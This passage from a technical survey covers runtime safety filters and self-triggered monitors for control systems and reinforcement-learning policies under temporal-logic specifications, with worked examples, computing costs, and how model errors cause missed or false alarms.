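A system that never leaves the band satisfies this, so S can be the largest set of states from which a controller can keep y in the band. Baird and Coogan compute this set by starting with all states in the band and repeatedly removing any state from which no input keeps the system in the remaining set. With half-second steps, for example, S allows a velocity of at most 0.2 at y = 1, because a higher velocity would take y out of the band at the next step.

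If the known controller keeps the state inside S, the rest of the old plan followed by one step of that controller is always a valid new plan, as in other predictive controllers. The filter therefore finds an input whatever the nominal controller proposes. The paper's general definition of S requires only that φ stays true, but in the case study the known controller also keeps the state inside S.

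The simulated system is a double integrator with acceleration between −1 and 1. In one run, with one-second steps, the nominal controller always commands full acceleration. The paper describes the output, but the velocities and inputs below follow from the model.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output y | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
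| Velocity | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Input after the filter | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

At step 1 the output y is still in the band, but the filter already replaces full acceleration with full braking because the velocity will carry y out of the band, to 2.1, at step 2. Any weaker braking would bring y back too late. A monitor that checks only the trace could not report a failed return before step 4.

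The output reaches more than twice its target of 1 because the formula limits how long an excursion lasts but not how far it goes. In another run, Baird and Coogan add a limit on size by requiring y to stay at or below 1.3 from two seconds after it first reaches that value. With a gentler, sinusoidal nominal input, y exceeded 1.3 once, for less than 2 seconds.

The guarantee also depends on the starting state. One run starts at rest at y = 0 and uses quarter-second steps. With an acceleration limit of 1, the system can move 1 unit and stop within 2 seconds, which is enough to reach the band. If it started at rest at y = −1, it would have to move 1.9 units, but in this model it can cover only 1.75 in 2 seconds, even at full acceleration, so no filter could satisfy the formula.

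### A learned policy behind the filter

Baird and Coogan test only constant and sinusoidal nominal inputs û, but their proof does not depend on how û is generated, so it would also apply to inputs from a neural network that is still exploring. With an exact model and a feasible start, every training episode would satisfy the formula.

The filter can also enforce recurring deadlines, which a filter that only brakes cannot do. One example is "from every step, reach the charger within 90 steps". A robot standing still anywhere else would violate this, so its state can't belong to S. The simplest valid S consists of resting at the charger. Every plan must then end there, so with N = 20 the learner could never go more than 20 steps away, although the formula allows trips several times as long. A larger N, or an S that includes whole round trips, would give the learner more freedom.

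A learner's state must also include which obligations are open. At steps 4 and 5 in the table, the output y is 1.1, the velocity is 0 and the nominal input is 1. The filter changes the input to 0 at step 4, because y must stay in the band until step 6, but leaves it unchanged at step 5. If the learner observes only output and velocity, the same action in the same state has two different effects, so the process it observes isn't Markov. Adding the remaining time in the band to the state fixes this.

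Computation time matters more in training than in operation. The filter took 0.0099 seconds per step in the one-second version of the example and 0.043 seconds in the quarter-second version, which is fast enough for both. But over a million training steps, 0.043 seconds per step adds about 12 hours. The filter solves a mixed-integer program, which Baird and Coogan say limits the approach to short horizons and relatively simple formulas.

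### Choosing when to look

A monitor with a model of the system doesn't have to observe it at every step. In *Sleep When Everything Looks Fine* (2023), Wang, Yu and colleagues describe a self-triggered monitor, which saves sensor energy by deciding after each observation when to make the next one.

The monitor uses the model to predict every state the system could reach under any permitted inputs, together with the sub-tasks that would then be open. It must observe the system no later than the first step at which one of these states lies outside its feasible set, and early enough to determine from the observed state which sub-tasks are complete. It picks the latest step that meets both conditions, up to a fixed maximum.

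Both conditions matter in the corridor. The agent must reach the goal by step 10, and the monitor's check at step 0 finds it four cells away. If the agent walked away at full speed, it would be seven cells away at step 3, with seven steps left, and eight away at step 4, with six left. The task can't become infeasible before step 4, so the monitor doesn't check again until then. Suppose the agent is then two cells from the goal. The task can't become infeasible before step 7, but the monitor checks at step 6 because by step 7 the agent could have reached the goal and moved one cell away, and a check then would miss the visit.

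Wang, Yu and colleagues prove that this monitor raises an alarm exactly when the task has become infeasible. The task cannot become infeasible between the monitor's observations. The proof assumes that the model is correct and that each observation gives the exact state.

In the paper's spacecraft simulation, one craft had to come close to another within 25 minutes, avoid debris and stay inside a cone-shaped approach corridor. It finished in 20 minutes, or 40 half-minute steps, and the monitor made 16 observations instead of 40. This 60 per cent reduction comes from a single trajectory, and the paper doesn't report how much computing time or energy the predictions used. In a drone simulation, the monitor made observations more often as a failing run approached the point where it could no longer meet the specification. The algorithm makes each interval between observations as long as possible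 without considering later ones, so it may not minimise the total number of observations.

### Testing a policy before it runs

Feasible sets require a model that a computer can work backwards through. Krasowski, Akella and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications*, need only a simulator and a controller that already works. Their robot drives to a goal while another object moves through the same space. Whenever the object is ahead and a straight-line prediction brings the two within 0.4 metres of each other in the next second, the robot must evade in a prescribed way:

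G((object ahead ∧ predicted distance ≤ 0.4 m) → evade)

To evade, it turns left or right, depending on the situation, until it faces at right angles to the direct route, then drives straight. A filter that only prevents collisions couldn't enforce a particular manoeuvre.

The method has three steps:

1. Test the existing controller with small random changes to its speed and turning rate.
2. Train a policy by reinforcement learning that may change the controller's inputs only within the same limits.
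3. Test the trained policy.

In both tests, all 50 simulated runs satisfied the formula. The calculation that SPoRt uses for its base policy then gives 92.3 per cent confidence that the robot satisfies the formula with a probability of at least 95 per cent. Raising that probability to 99 per cent at the same confidence would require about 255 runs, all successful.

The first test does not certify the training episodes, because a learner doesn't choose its changes at random. Random changes of up to 0.01 radians per second mostly cancel out, and over 300 steps of 0.033 seconds they typically turn the robot by about 0.003 radians. A learner that always pushes the same way could turn it by 0.1 radians, unless the controller corrects the drift. The trained policy mostly chose actions near the limits. For this reason, Krasowski and colleagues repeat the test after training. In her doctoral thesis,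 *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski (2024) adds that a policy must be verified again after every further update.

Learning improved performance very little, if at all. The average score over 200 runs was 0.76 with the original controller and 0.78 after learning, with standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.32. If the two sets of runs were independent, chance could easily produce this difference. The limits left little room for improvement, since a change of 0.002 metres per second moves the robot only 2 centimetres in 10 seconds.

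The specification also contains no deadline, so a run can satisfy it without reaching the goal. A run that breaks the formula scores −1. Any other run scores the fraction of the distance to the goal that the robot covered, plus the fraction of the time limit left over, so a robot that reaches the goal should score about 1 or more. (The printed formula adds this score up once per step, which doesn't fit the reported values.) The lowest of the trained policy's 50 test scores was 0.221, so at least one certified run ended far from the goal. Adding "reach the goal within 300 steps" to the formula would have made this test fail.

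Krasowski and colleagues also ran the policy on real robots in the Robotarium, a laboratory that researchers can use remotely. The policy was fast enough for this because it makes no safety predictions during the run. They show example paths from these runs but give no success rate.

### The cost of the sets

The total computing time is the number of feasible sets multiplied by the time needed to compute each one. The number of sets grows in proportion to the time horizon, according to Yu and colleagues, but the time per set may grow exponentially with the number of state variables. On a grid with 100 values per variable, position and velocity along one axis give 10,000 states. A robot moving in a plane has 100 million, and a quadrotor with 12 variables has 10²⁴. Yu and colleagues avoid a grid for their planar robot because its linear equations allow an exact calculation. For most of their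 other examples, they divide the space into boxes and compute approximate sets.

Longer formulas have more stages. Each of the three visits in the planar robot's task can be open or complete, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations. With half-second steps, the monitor needs about 250 sets in total. Ten visits with the same time window would need up to 1,024 sets per step, but far fewer if their windows didn't overlap.

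Nested operators can require even more feasible sets. *Model Predictive Online Monitoring of Dynamical Systems for Nested Signal Temporal Logic* (Han, Li and Yin, 2025) extends the method to formulas such as G[0,10] F[0,5] (temperature in range). Its monitor records whether the temperature was in range at each minute, and uses a separate feasible set for each possible record. After 15 minutes, 29,970 records are compatible with the formula. For this formula, though, the monitor would only need to track how many minutes in a row the room has now been out of range. That number is between 0 and 5, so six sets per step would be enough. The countdowns that Kalagarla and colleagues use in learning compress the history in the same way.

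Han and colleagues prove that their monitor never gives a false alarm or misses a real one if the sets it uses are exact. They acknowledge that these sets are still difficult to compute for highly nonlinear systems with long horizons.

### Missed and false alarms

If an approximate feasible set is too large, the monitor may fail to raise an alarm in a state from which the specification can no longer be satisfied, while a set that is too small may cause false alarms. For safety-critical systems, Yu and colleagues recommend using a set that is too small rather than too large.

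A wrong model can cause either error, even if the computation is exact. In the room-heating example, the room must also reach 20 °C by minute 8. The outside temperature is 0 °C, and the model uses a heater coefficient of 0.08 per minute. The true coefficient determines the lowest temperature at minute 4 from which the room can still warm up in time.

| True heater coefficient | Lowest feasible temperature at minute 4 | Error of a monitor that assumes 0.08 |
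|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 12.8 °C | misses an alarm between 10.5 and 12.8 °C |
| 0.08 | 10.5 °C | none |
| 0.09 | 8.1 °C | gives a false alarm between 8.1 and 10.5 °C |

A missed alarm of this kind is a late alarm. The room warms more slowly than predicted, so it falls outside a later feasible set and triggers the alarm then, or at minute 8 at the latest. By then the agent may have no alternative left. A false alarm may make the agent abandon a task it could have finished.

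Under random disturbances, an agent may be able to meet a deadline from some states without being able to guarantee it. Suppose that at most one of the corridor agent's remaining moves can fail and leave it where it is. With five steps left, it is certain to be able to reach a goal four cells away. It can reach a goal five cells away only if no move fails, and it cannot reach one six cells away. A monitor could compute both limits and report "can still guarantee", "may still succeed" or "too late". The middle verdict would signal the agent to change its plan while it could still meet the deadline.

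A disturbance can leave Baird and Coogan's filter with no solution to its next problem, because their proof assumes that the state follows the model exactly. They leave bounded uncertainty to future work. An earlier design by Abate, Feron and Coogan, *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019), allows for disturbances by using a backup controller and checking at every step whether recovery is possible. *Disturbance Bounds for Signal Temporal Logic Task Satisfaction* (2021) instead starts from a finished controller, uses optimisation to compute how large a disturbance it tolerates, and tests the bound on a simulated Segway. The bounds are conservative, so the controller may tolerate larger disturbances.
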